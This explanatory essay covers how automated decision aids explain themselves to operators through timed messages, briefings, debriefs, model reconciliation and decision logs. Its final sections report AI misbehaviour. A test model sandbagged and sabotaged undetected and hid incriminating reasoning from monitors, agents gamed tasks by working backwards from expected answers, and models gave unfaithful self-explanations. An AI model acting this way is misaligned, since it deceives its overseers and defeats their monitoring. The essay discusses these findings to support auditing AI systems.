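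But the published averages don't support the advice. Vogl and colleagues prefer the opaque display with voluntary handover, which averaged 72.7 when the four tasks are weighted equally. The transparent display with voluntary handover averaged 75.7. With forced handover, the opaque display averaged 67.0 and the transparent one 66.3. Vogl and colleagues didn't test this average, and the 3-point advantage comes entirely from radio calls, so it doesn't prove that transparency is better. Still, it makes opacity hard to justify as a default until the researchers resolve the contradictions.

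Even if the panel did raise workload, that would be weak evidence against other kinds of explanation. The panel showed a continuous workload estimate and added controls to operate. A message such as "Taking the radio: workload high" would appear only at the handover and take less than two seconds to read. The study didn't test messages like this, or transparency on request, which the researchers recommend.

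Chiou and colleagues' results suggest testing a system that stays quiet while it does what the operator expects, gives a short reason when it proposes a change, and provides further detail if the operator asks. An operator who had to approve each transfer would get the reason before deciding. In an emergency, the system might have to act first. Vogl and colleagues accept forced takeovers in cases such as an imminent collision, provided the system clearly justifies them and lets the crew regain control quickly.

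### Adapting the explanation to the operator

A system could also adapt its explanations instead of the operator's tasks. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose a system that uses brain activity, heart signals and eye movements to estimate an operator's workload, stress and emotions. It would combine these into an estimate of the operator's trust, then change the timing, detail and format of its explanations. An overloaded operator would get a short summary, while one with time to spare might get more detail.

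This is a conceptual proposal, and its usefulness would depend heavily on how accurately the sensors detect overload. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10% of the time. The system detects 80% of these moments but also flags 20% of normal moments as overload. In 100 moments, it would flag overload correctly 8 times and wrongly 18 times. More than two-thirds of the shortened explanations would therefore go to an operator who had time for the full version.

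Shortening explanations under high workload is risky even when the system correctly judges that the operator is overloaded. Overload encourages automation bias, so the operator may lose the explanation when they most need it to catch a mistake. A better rule might be to keep the one detail that could expose an error and postpone the rest.

Fernando and colleagues also suggest reassuring explanations to recover trust when an AI system performs badly. This conflicts with calibrated trust, because reassurance could keep trust high after the system has become less accurate. They also mention correcting the problem and giving confidence indicators, which would be safer if the indicators showed the decline accurately. A system that adjusts its explanations to maintain trust needs an independent check that the trust is deserved.

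A system could time some explanations based on the task itself, without sensors. A cockpit system already has data on whether a radio call is in progress or an alarm is active, and could hold a non-urgent explanation until the call or alarm ends. This would not detect that a pilot was tired or worried, but it would avoid guessing at emotions from a heartbeat. Vogl and colleagues' task-based workload model makes this kind of estimate in real time, although they used it to transfer tasks rather than to time explanations.

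### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing guidance on machine learning in aviation, including systems that advise pilots. In the 2026 paper *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA states that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It also asks for a clear and workable role for people, with training, alerts and ways to override the system and recover.

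Under this principle, a system could show a full comparison of diversion airports while an aircraft is cruising, but only the main reason for its recommendation during an approach. The principle gives no fixed number of words or seconds for an explanation. Timing would also depend on the operational context, since an explanation that is fast enough for a planning room may come too late in a cockpit.

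EASA has published its more detailed guidance in non-binding concept papers. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* was meant to give applicants an early view of what the agency might expect from systems that assist people. The trade publication AIN (2024) reported that a second issue refined that guidance and extended it to systems that work with people as a team. The EASA paper covers explainability during development and after operations in a different chapter from human factors.

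The agency has since begun turning this work into regulatory material. According to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published a proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications, ways to comply with them, and guidance. EASA drafted it in response to the European Union's AI Act and wants to eventually extend the framework to other areas of aviation.

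The proposal is a consultation document, so it doesn't create legal duties. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* gave February as the consultation's end date and 2026 as the expected date of a second proposal. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the second proposal would link the general framework to existing aviation rules. EASA's plan for this work covers regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers and ground equipment, so the eventual requirements could apply well beyond the cockpit.

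## How briefing and debriefing can replace explanation in the moment

Even a well-timed explanation takes some of the operator's attention during the mission. Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, argued in 2021 that this works against the purpose of automation, which is usually to let people do more in the same time or with less effort. Operators who have to follow what the machine is doing and why lose some of that benefit, often when they are busiest. Sometimes an explanation can't arrive in time because an enemy is jamming the radio link or a spacecraft is too far from Earth.

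Miller proposes moving part of the explanation to quieter periods before and after the mission, an approach he calls displaced transparency. Human crews already agree on goals and methods in a briefing and discuss their decisions in a debrief, so they have less to explain to each other in flight.

Briefing and debriefing can replace only some of the explanation given during a mission. An instructor can cover the machine's goals, methods and known weaknesses beforehand, and a debrief can cover what data the machine had at each decision and how it used them. The live display still has to show the machine's current state and any change of plan.

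In the vehicle and convoy experiments, more detail generally didn't raise workload ratings. Miller responds that researchers have rarely studied truly overloaded operators and have often used questionnaires too coarse to detect a short overload. His argument is stronger for time than for workload, because even easy text takes seconds to read.

### A plan that answers questions in advance

Miller illustrates the value of a briefing with a reconnaissance mission. In the version below, an operator supervises an uncrewed aircraft, and both work from the same plan:

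- **0:00 to 1:00, ingress.** The aircraft flies to the search area.
- **1:00 to 2:00, search.** It looks for a target.
- **2:00, decision.** If it has found a target, it monitors the target for an hour. If not, it flies to an exit point and leaves.

If 45 minutes pass without a message, the operator can still work out something at all three SAT levels. The aircraft is on its way to the search area and, at a steady speed, about three-quarters of the way there (level 1). It is going there to search (level 2), and it should begin in 15 minutes (level 3).

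The plan also makes later messages shorter. If the aircraft reports a target at 1:30, the operator can expect it to start monitoring at 2:00. If instead its first message is "Monitoring" at 2:10, the operator can infer that it found a target.

One report of a deviation can update the whole schedule. Suppose the aircraft reports at 0:45, "Headwind, 20 minutes late."

| Event | Original plan | After the message |
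|---|---|---|
| Search begins | 1:00 | 1:20 |
| Decision to monitor or leave | 2:00 | 2:20 |
| Monitoring ends, if there is a target | 3:00 | 3:20 |

The operator can read those four words in about a second. A full account of the new schedule and the reasons for it might take 40 words and 10 seconds to read. But the short message works only if the briefing settled what happens after a delay. The table assumes that every phase keeps its full length. If the aircraft had to finish searching by 2:00 despite the delay, the same message would mean a 40-minute search.

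Miller acknowledges that the operator's picture can be wrong if no further communication is possible. The operator can infer less from silence when the radio link is unreliable. Suppose that by 0:45 the aircraft has departed from the plan on 10% of missions, and that it always tries to report this and gets through 80% of the time. If the operator has heard nothing, the chance that the aircraft has departed from the plan falls to about 2% (0.02 / 0.92). If jamming blocks every message, the chance stays at 10%. A regular automatic signal would help the operator tell these two situations apart.

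### Explaining only the difference

Miller suggests that displaced transparency may work through model reconciliation, an idea from research on automated planning. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues objected that earlier software explained a plan only in terms of the machine's own model, and they called this kind of explanation a soliloquy. They argued that an explanation should address the differences between the machine's model and what the person believes.

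A model here is a list of facts about the starting situation, the goals, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Let M_R be the machine's model and M_H the operator's idea of M_R. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π under model M, which is infinite if the plan fails. C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan under M.

The machine chooses a plan π\* that is cheapest under its own model:

C(π\*, M_R) = C\*(M_R)

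The plan needs explaining if the operator's model contains a cheaper one:

C(π\*, M_H) > C\*(M_H)

A complete explanation E is a set of changes that turns M_H into a new model M′, in which the machine's plan is the cheapest:

C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′)

Every change in E has to agree with M_R. A minimal explanation is the smallest E that satisfies the last equation.

Suppose the aircraft has found a target but leaves at 2:00. The operator expected it to stay, believing it had fuel for 140 minutes, because an hour of monitoring and a 50-minute flight home would take 110 minutes. But a leak has left it with fuel for only 80 minutes. Under M_R, monitoring has infinite cost because the aircraft wouldn't get home.

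The wind has also shifted slightly and the aircraft has switched to its backup camera, so the two models differ on those points too. A complete explanation would include all three differences, but neither the wind nor the camera affects the choice, so the minimal explanation is "Fuel for 80 minutes."

Whether one fact is enough depends on the alternatives the operator considers. In this example, the aircraft can monitor for a full hour or leave. If the operator could order a shorter stay, 80 minutes of fuel would seem to allow half an hour of monitoring, and leaving immediately would look wrong again. The aircraft would then have to give another fact, such as that the leak is getting worse.

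Reconciliation moves the operator's model toward the machine's even when the machine's model is wrong. In the vehicle task, suppose the Recommender has left out the rain, but the operator assumes it was included. Removing the rain from the operator's model makes the plan look best, so the minimal explanation is "No rain on the route." The formula makes the explanation short and relevant, but the operator still has to check it against the map.

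### How people used these explanations

The 2017 paper tested its methods only on computer-generated problems. A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tried them with people in a mock search and rescue task. A robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map, and its commander outside had an old one.

In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and justified 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants had to show that each route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal. The first group had little reason to be brief because it had no time limit and the maps had few differences.

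In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. But even when a route was the best one on their own map, they asked for an explanation about a third of the time. A briefing that made the maps match would therefore probably reduce requests for explanations but not end them.

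A machine can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the operator expects, but it may have to take a worse route. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and took an average of 2.5 facts to explain. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. Routes that already looked best to the commander needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. If a briefing covers the relevant differences between the robot's information and the commander's, the robot can take its best route without a long explanation. A briefing can't cover rubble that the robot discovers halfway through the mission.

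The experiment didn't include a robot with a wrong map, so it doesn't show whether these explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes.

### Short explanations now, lasting ones later

A minimal explanation can stop working when the operator learns something else. The 2017 paper illustrates this with Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. If someone who doesn't know this wonders why the robot tucks in its arm, the minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

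Later, the person learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. They don't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso automatically, so they expect a separate crouching step. The robot's original plan looks wrong to them again, although everything they have learned is true.

Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second type, the minimally monotonic explanation, which is the shortest one that remains valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, the explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers the torso.

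Lasting explanations seem better suited to a debrief because they are never shorter than minimal ones and can take far longer to compute. In four rover test problems, the machine's and human's models differed in ten ways, and either type of explanation needed only one or two facts. The software found the minimal explanations in under two minutes, but the lasting ones took between 34 and 63 minutes. Faster computers would reduce these times, but the search grows very quickly as the models diverge. A pilot on approach can't wait an hour for an explanation, though that delay may be acceptable before a debrief the next morning.

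Explanations after the event can also leave more out. In the follow-up, Chakraborti and colleagues point out that if a robot has driven through a corridor that the commander thought was blocked, the commander can infer that the way is clear. An operator who sees the reconnaissance aircraft land with 30 minutes of fuel instead of 90 will know that it lost some. But the fuel gauge doesn't show whether the leak began before or after 2:00, and the debrief would still have to establish what the aircraft's sensors showed when it decided to leave.

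### Finding out what the operator believes

Model reconciliation depends on knowing the human's model, M_H, and the 2017 paper assumed the machine had it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, because users would have to describe everything they believe. It instead uses a large language model to predict the relevant difference between the human's model and the machine's from the user's question.

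*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) rejects estimates of what the recipient believes because nobody could verify them. Its system instead produces a reconciled account of the task's state, which researchers can evaluate without such estimates. A drawback is that the system may tell the recipient things they already know.

A debrief allows time to ask the operator, "What did you expect the aircraft to do at 2:00, and why?" The answer may also reveal something missing from the machine's model. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a system in which the person and the robot can correct each other in ordinary language, since neither is likely to start with a complete model.

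An operator who has seen how a mission ended may misremember what they expected. A crew could reduce this problem by writing down their expectations during the briefing. Even then, several explanations may be equally short. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people can value some of these more than others, although a formula that compares explanations only by length treats them as equivalent.

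### Teams that ask fewer questions

Miller's argument also draws on research showing that well-prepared human teams often communicate less. Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, trained teams to switch from explicit to implicit coordination when stress and workload were high. This meant using shared mental models to anticipate what a teammate would need, rather than asking for information and telling each other what to do. The trained teams performed better than they had before the training and than a control group did.

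Researchers often measure this kind of coordination with the anticipation ratio, the number of times team members send information divided by the number of times they request it. A team that sends information 30 times and requests it 20 times has a ratio of 1.5. A high ratio suggests that people are anticipating each other's needs, but it doesn't show that all the information was useful.

Entin and Serfaty's result supports the idea that preparation can replace some communication during a task. But the teams included only humans, and the training taught coordination strategies as well as better use of mental models. The result therefore doesn't show how much an operator would gain just from hearing in advance how a machine works.

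### Miller's predictions and the nearest test

Miller predicts that overloaded operators will at best take in only part of a live explanation, and that the attempt could be a disastrous distraction. He expects much of the same information to be useful if operators receive it at a quieter time, such as in training years earlier or in a review weeks later. He also expects repeated planning and debriefing to build understanding, so that later missions require less communication.

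Miller had not tested these predictions when he published them. If he is right, operators who receive explanations only before and after missions should do about as well as those who also receive them during missions, and better when workload is highest. Debriefs improve the performance of human teams on average, but that doesn't show they can replace a machine's live explanations.

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, came closer to a test with a machine. They studied 30 three-person teams flying a simulated drone to photograph targets. Two members of each team were participants, who believed that the third, the pilot, was an autonomous agent. The pilot was actually a research assistant following a script. During the missions, the researchers introduced equipment failures and mistakes by the supposed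 agent.

Each team received coordination, calibration or control training. In coordination training, the agent sent and requested information earlier than usual during one practice mission, to encourage its teammates to do the same. In calibration training, the researchers used the practice mission to lower participants' expectations of the agent and encourage them to keep working with it when it failed.

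Teams with coordination training had higher anticipation ratios, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Trust in the agent held up better over time in teams with calibration training, but these teams performed no better than the control group.

These results give limited support to Miller. Calibration training is closer to displaced transparency than coordination training is, because it showed people the machine's weaknesses in advance. But the performance gains came from coordination training, which taught a habit of communicating early. Johnson and colleagues suggest that teaching people about an agent's limitations may help calibrate trust. Steady trust could be well calibrated if people already expected the failures, but it could also mean that they responded too little to new evidence.

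### Spreading explanation over four phases

The MAD-HATR project planned a more direct test. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that recommends ways to stop small hostile drones. The version the project started from didn't tell operators why a response was unavailable. It could also act on its own under certain conditions, which confused operators who didn't know those conditions.

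To decide what operators need to know, the project combines the SAT levels with a framework that Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, published in 2013. Lyons describes four models that a robot should help people form:

- The **intentional model** covers the robot's design, purpose and intent.
- The **task model** covers what the robot is doing, how it does it and how far it has got.
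- The **analytic model** covers the principles or algorithms behind its decisions.
- The **environment model** covers the conditions around it and what they mean for the task.

Lyons also wants the robot to show what it has detected about the person's state. Barber and colleagues focus on the four models and spread them over training, briefing, task and debrief. The examples in this table are invented.

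| Phase | What it mainly supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Intentional model | The system may jam a drone without approval if it comes within 500 metres. |
| Briefing | Task, analytic and environment models | A hospital is nearby, so today's rules prohibit jamming in the northern zone. |
| Task | Current state and important clarifications | "Jamming unavailable: northern zone." |
| Debrief | Corrections to all four models | The drone crossed the boundary at 14:05, which is why the recommendation changed. |

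The live message is four words long because the operator already knows why the northern zone matters. Someone who missed the briefing would also need the rule and the reason for it. The operator could ask for more or less detail in every phase.

Barber and colleagues proposed an experiment with six groups. One would receive extra transparency in all four phases, one in none, and each of the other four in all but one. The researchers would repeat the briefing, task and debrief several times to see how shared understanding, trust and reliance changed.

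The most useful test of Miller's claim compares people who receive the extra information in every phase with people who receive it only before and after the task. If both groups perform equally well, and better than a group that never receives it, briefing and debriefing have replaced the live explanation. The researchers note that operators would still need some basic information during the task to do it at all.

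The design would be less informative about debriefs. If training and debriefing teach the same lesson, removing only one might make no difference, even though removing both would. The experiment also has no group that receives transparency only in the debrief. Testing every combination of the four phases would take 16 groups.

No results from this experiment appear to be public. In a summary of a later stage of the project, SoarTech, the company developing the system, promises better calibrated trust, more efficient communication and optimal reliance, but these are aims rather than findings.

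### When a debrief comes too late

A debrief can't change the outcome of the mission just flown. Suppose a faulty sensor reported a leak that the reconnaissance aircraft didn't have. The crew may discover this afterwards and recognise the fault next time, but they have already lost the target. Operators therefore need to receive information during the mission if it emerges after the briefing and could change the current decision, even if it adds to their workload.

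A debrief also saves attention only if the operator works with the machine again. Suppose each second of attention counts as 0.1 units in a quiet period and 1 unit during a mission. A ten-minute debrief in a quiet period then uses 60 units. If it spares the operator from reading ten 4-second explanations on each later mission, it saves 40 units per mission, and by the end of the second mission it has saved more than it used. If the operator moves to a different system after one mission, the debrief uses 20 units more than it saves. Forgetting matters too, since an operator who remembers only half of the lesson by the second mission would just break even.

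People who regularly plan and debrief together can also become too comfortable with each other's reasoning. Miller warns of groupthink and of teams gradually accepting unsafe practices as normal. Repeated debriefs with a machine could teach a crew to explain away the machine's mistakes. Someone should therefore ask whether each decision was right, as well as whether the crew now understands it.

A debrief can also mislead an operator if developers update or retrain the system afterward. Suppose the operator learns in a debrief that the Recommender overlooks rain, and an update then fixes this but introduces an error in the fuel calculation. The operator checks the rain, finds it correctly included, and accepts a bad plan with more confidence than before. Even a minimally monotonic explanation doesn't prevent this, because it stays valid as the operator learns more about the same M_R, and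 the update has replaced M_R with a different model.

The next briefing should cover what has changed since the last debrief. For a planner with an explicit list of facts, developers can compare the old list with the new one. That is much harder for a deep learning system, whose calculations Barber and colleagues describe as usually too complex to interpret directly. Developers could instead run the old and new versions of the system on the same past missions. If the new version chooses a different vehicle on 6 of the last 50 missions, the briefing can focus on those 6.

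## How a machine reconstructs and explains a mission afterwards

To explain in a debrief why the reconnaissance aircraft left its target at 2:00, the machine needs a record of the information it had at the time and a way to identify which parts of that information led to the decision.

### Two early systems

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described Debrief, a program that answered questions about the missions of a simulated fighter pilot. The user could pick an event from a mission summary, such as the pilot starting to use weapons, and ask why it happened. Debrief could also explain an assessment, such as the conclusion that the rules of engagement allowed an attack.

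During the mission, Debrief stored each important decision along with everything that had changed in the simulated pilot's working memory since the previous one. It then explained a decision in four steps:

1. Rebuild the situation from the stored changes.
2. Run the decision again, cut off from the flight simulator, to check that the pilot makes the same choice.
3. Remove one fact at a time and run the decision again. If the choice changes, that fact mattered.
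4. Report the facts that mattered and any other action the pilot would have taken without them.

Debrief needed seven runs with altered situations to explain the use of weapons. One fact that mattered was that the other aircraft was known to be hostile. Debrief also reported that the pilot might have flown toward that aircraft instead if the situation had been slightly different.

The method can miss causes. If the pilot acted because no warning had arrived, there may be no stored fact to remove. Developers can avoid this by recording "unknown" explicitly. Removing facts one at a time can also miss causes when each is enough on its own. Suppose an aircraft will go home if its fuel is low or the weather is bad, and both are true. Removing either fact leaves the decision unchanged, so neither seems to matter. Testing pairs of facts would reveal this, but ten facts would require 45 more runs.

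US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief, a program that explains a simulated pilot's behavior, and found its explanations very helpful for judging whether the simulated pilot behaved properly. They often wanted to question statements within an explanation, so Johnson added explanations of the simulated pilot's assessments. This was an early trial to improve the program, and Johnson reported no measurements of how much it helped.

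Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described a simpler system for Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers, and the game logs shots, new units and tasks, and changes to either. In the review afterwards, the player can click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon, which cover its mission, mission status, organisation, casualties and ammunition.

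The program fills in prepared sentences with details from the log and doesn't rerun decisions. It can show the player that a platoon has to secure a building's perimeter before assaulting it, but not why that order matters, because the game's task instructions include the steps but not the reasons for them.

Early versions of the game also explained the behaviour of smaller units. Van Lent and colleagues removed these explanations, partly to keep players focused on platoons and partly because they exposed behaviour that didn't match Army doctrine. That may be reasonable in a game meant to teach doctrine, but in a debrief about a working decision aid, a mismatch between what the machine should do and what it does is one of the most useful things the crew could learn.

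### What to record and which moments to review

A useful log entry for a decision aid contains the inputs and their times, the estimates the system made from them, the options it compared, the score it gave each one, and the one it chose. It should also identify the software version so that developers can run the same system again.

Rejected options are easy to lose because nothing happens as a result of them. *Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that keeps them for reviewers of long runs by AI research agents. Across the 28 runs in a study with 14 participants, the agent postponed an average of 22 options per run and ruled out an average of 6. Reviewers could open each option to read the recorded reason.

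The log must also show what the operator saw and did, on the same clock. Suppose a system recommends a vehicle at 14:05:10 and the operator rejects it at 14:05:24. If the operator's console clock is 20 seconds behind, the combined log will show the rejection six seconds before the recommendation. It will look as if the operator ignored the machine's advice, when in fact they had 14 seconds to consider it.

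Combining records after a mission can make earlier decisions look careless. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, point out that data may be more complete afterwards, because people and robots may have had only part of each other's information during the mission. A debrief should therefore show when each team member received each fact. Otherwise, the crew may blame the machine for ignoring a report it never received.

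Reviewers don't have time to read every entry, so software has to suggest which moments to look at. Full Spectrum Command marks nine kinds of event on its timeline. Six are deaths and injuries among friendly soldiers, enemies and civilians, and the others are first contact with the enemy and the start and end of platoon tasks. These markers would help a reviewer find where a mission went wrong, but they could miss a bad decision that happened to turn out well.

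*AgentSpy* (2026) gives examples of such decisions by AI agents on computer tasks. Some agents worked backwards from the expected answer instead of calculating the result, and one searched the web although the task didn't call for it. Two assessors who read reports on the agents' recorded behaviour agreed almost perfectly on where such decisions had occurred.

The software could select for the crew's review every decision that the operator overrode, those where the top two options had close scores, and a few others at random. Suppose a hidden fault affects 10% of the remaining decisions. If the crew reviews two of these at random after each mission, the chance of including an affected one is 19% for a single mission and 88% over ten, though the crew would still have to recognise the fault.

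### The Lincoln Laboratory's replay tool

A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a debriefing tool that combines video replay with a language model. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works for a person and an AI agent who have 15 minutes to build a house together in Minecraft.

The main version of the agent follows a decision tree, a set of branching rules that people can read. The tree has five phases, and the agent moves through them as the house gets built. It also infers what the person is doing from where they are. The agent can gather materials and make tools but can't place blocks, so it has to cooperate with the person.

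During the game, software writes a log as structured text. Each entry gives the time, each player's position and action, and what each is carrying. For the agent, it also gives the phase, the active branches of the tree and the rule selected. The software adds an entry when something changes instead of at fixed intervals, to keep the file easy to analyse. Over 15 minutes, logging ten times a second would produce 9,000 entries, while logging only changes would produce 180 if one occurred every five seconds on average.

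The software also records video from the person's viewpoint, from the agent's viewpoint and from above. In the debrief, the person watches the first two videos side by side, with markers on the timeline where the agent made a decision.

The person can type questions at any point. For each question, the tool sends the language model GPT-4 the following text:

- a description of the mission, the players' abilities and how the agent makes decisions, which someone writes before the game
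- the complete event log
- the conversation so far and the new question
- the time currently showing on the video, so that the person can ask about what is happening "now".

GPT-4 doesn't receive the video. If the agent walks into a wall and the log records only its position, the person can see the collision, but GPT-4 can only infer it from the position.

Gu and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps chopping wood although the person already has enough for the whole house. The person notices this in the replay and asks which phase the agent was in. The log records the phase, which may help the person understand why the agent kept going and how to work with it in the next game. To find the exact cause, the person might still have to look at the selected rule, which may not take their supplies into account.

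The testbed also includes an agent controlled by a language model. The software saves this agent's conversation with the person, so the debrief can show what the person asked for and what the agent replied. An explanation of why the agent chose a particular action is harder to verify because there is no decision tree to check it against.

Gu and colleagues hadn't yet tested whether the tool helps people. They planned a study with three rounds of building, in which only some participants would use the tool after each round. To test participants' mental models, the researchers could introduce faults into the agent's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people could identify them. Gu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour, based on its logs, were clear but not always accurate.

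Long missions are also difficult for a tool that sends the whole log with every question. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to summarise 548 logs of AI agents answering questions. The model failed to produce a summary for 99 of them (18%), even with up to 20 attempts each. Some logs were too long for it to process at once.

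### One decision from log to answer

The invented entry below comes from the vehicle task. The planner scores each vehicle from 0 to 100 on three factors, multiplies each score by its factor's weight and adds the results.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | Recommendation at 14:05:10, answer due by 14:05:35 |
| Inputs | 13:20 weather report: both routes clear |
| Weights | Travel time 50%, fuel 30%, concealment 20% |
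| Vehicle 1, coastal route | Time 90, fuel 60, concealment 70. Total: 77 |
| Vehicle 2, inland route | Time 70, fuel 80, concealment 75. Total: 74 |
| Planner's choice | Vehicle 1 |
| Operator's response | 14:05:24, sent vehicle 2. Note: "Rain on coastal route" |

In the debrief, the crew find a 14:00 weather report that showed the rain. It had reached the operator's map but not the planner.

The crew first rerun the planner with its original inputs. It again scores vehicle 1 at 77 and vehicle 2 at 74, so the log contains enough to reproduce the decision. The crew then replace the old weather report with the new one. Rain reduces vehicle 1's time score from 90 to 75 and its total to 69.5. Vehicle 2 still scores 74, so the planner now recommends vehicle 2, which the operator chose.

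The crew can also calculate how much rain would have changed the recommendation. Vehicle 1 gets 32 points from fuel and concealment, so its total falls below 74 when its time score falls below 84. If a light shower had reduced the time score to 86, vehicle 1 would have stayed ahead, and the operator's override would have gone against the planner's priorities even though it had rained.

Johnson's method of removing one factor at a time gives a broader explanation. Vehicle 2 wins by 39 to 32 when travel time is removed, but vehicle 1 still wins when either fuel or concealment is removed. The planner therefore chose vehicle 1 because of its travel time, which is the score that the missing weather report affected.

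The lesson for the crew is to compare the time of the planner's weather report with the time on the map. The developers need to find out why the planner didn't receive the 14:00 report.

### What would have happened otherwise

The rerun shows what the planner would have recommended with better information, but not what would have happened if the operator had sent vehicle 1. To estimate that, the crew would need a simulation of the vehicle, the road and the rain, and the estimate would be only as good as the simulation. Predicting how the operator would have reacted to different advice would also require a model of the operator.

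Webb and Hunt's proposal for human-robot teams depends on such a model. Their system would estimate people's trust during a mission using signs such as how often they take control from a robot. It would combine these signs in a Bayesian network, which updates the probabilities of linked statements as evidence arrives. If trust fell too low for the task, the robot might apologise, explain itself or hand over some control.

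After the mission, the system would compare its trust estimates with what people did and, if there was time, with their answers in surveys and interviews. It would then adjust how much each sign of trust counts. For example, it might have estimated high trust because the operator stayed close to the robot, although the operator rejected most of the robot's suggestions and later reported low trust. For the next mission, closeness would count for less. The system would also simulate other actions the robot could have taken, to find out whether any would have worked better.

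Webb and Hunt outline this approach but report no working version of the debrief. In the experiment they describe, 22 people each worked with two robots. Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Matching movements may therefore be another sign of trust that a system could measure, but the experiment didn't test the adjustment of the estimates or the simulations.

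Simulated people may not behave like the real ones. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replayed recorded sessions between programmers and AI coding agents, with a simulated user in place of the programmer. Some participants noticed that the simulated user wrote more formally or at greater length than they did. A simulated operator could differ from the real one in more important ways, such as by reading every explanation.

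Webb and Hunt also propose judging the robot's actions by whether they produced enough trust for the task. They recognise the danger of too much trust and include ways to reduce it. But as with Fernando and colleagues' reassuring explanations, someone still has to check separately whether the robot deserves the trust.

Reruns are also harder to interpret if the adviser is a language model, because it can answer the same question differently each time. The recommendation could change in a single rerun by chance. Suppose the adviser recommends vehicle 1 in 14 of 20 reruns with the old weather report and in 5 of 20 with the new one. The new report probably made a difference, but nobody can be certain that it would have changed the original recommendation.

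### Convincing explanations that are wrong

Suppose the operator asks why the planner used a 45-minute-old weather report, and a language model replies, "The planner judged the report recent enough for a short journey." The log contains no such judgement, even though the reply sounds reasonable. The crew can test the explanation by changing the time on the report from 13:20 to 08:20 and running the planner again. If the scores are still 77 and 74, the planner probably ignores a report's age.

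Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what caused the decision. An unfaithful explanation can do more harm in a debrief than no explanation, because the crew will rely on it in the next mission. For example, an operator who is wrongly told that the planner checks the age of weather reports might stop checking it themselves.

The problem also arises when a language model explains its own decisions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes earlier findings that models often give convincing justifications for decisions caused by hidden biases or shortcuts. Researchers can detect this by giving a model two versions of a question, one with a misleading hint. If the hint changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause.

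A more natural explanation isn't necessarily more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to show which edits to a text would change their own decision about it. Larger models did this more faithfully. Guiding the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence people would cite, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often. A crew that chose the explanation closest to their own reasoning could therefore choose the less accurate one.

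*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing measures of faithfulness aren't suitable for explanations that language models give of themselves. In a debrief, a passed faithfulness test should therefore count as evidence, but not proof, that an explanation is right.

Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the log includes this text, it is probably better evidence than an explanation the model writes the next day, but it can also be incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

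In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could perform badly on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Because these tests concerned hidden misconduct, they are weak evidence of how often the model would misstate its reasons for an ordinary recommendation. But OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought, and such methods are also necessary for debriefs.

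### How to check each answer

In the vehicle example, the age of the weather report comes straight from the log, the effect of the rain from a rerun, and the supposed judgement about the report's age from a language model. On a chat screen, all three answers would look equally reliable.

| Source of the answer | How to check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Open the entry and compare it with a separate record, such as the weather service's copy | The log may omit an input or show the wrong time |
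| Rerun | Confirm that the same software with the original inputs makes the original choice | Two causes may hide each other, or a simulation may be unrealistic |
| Language model | Find the log entry or rerun that supports each claim | True statements may add up to a misleading story |

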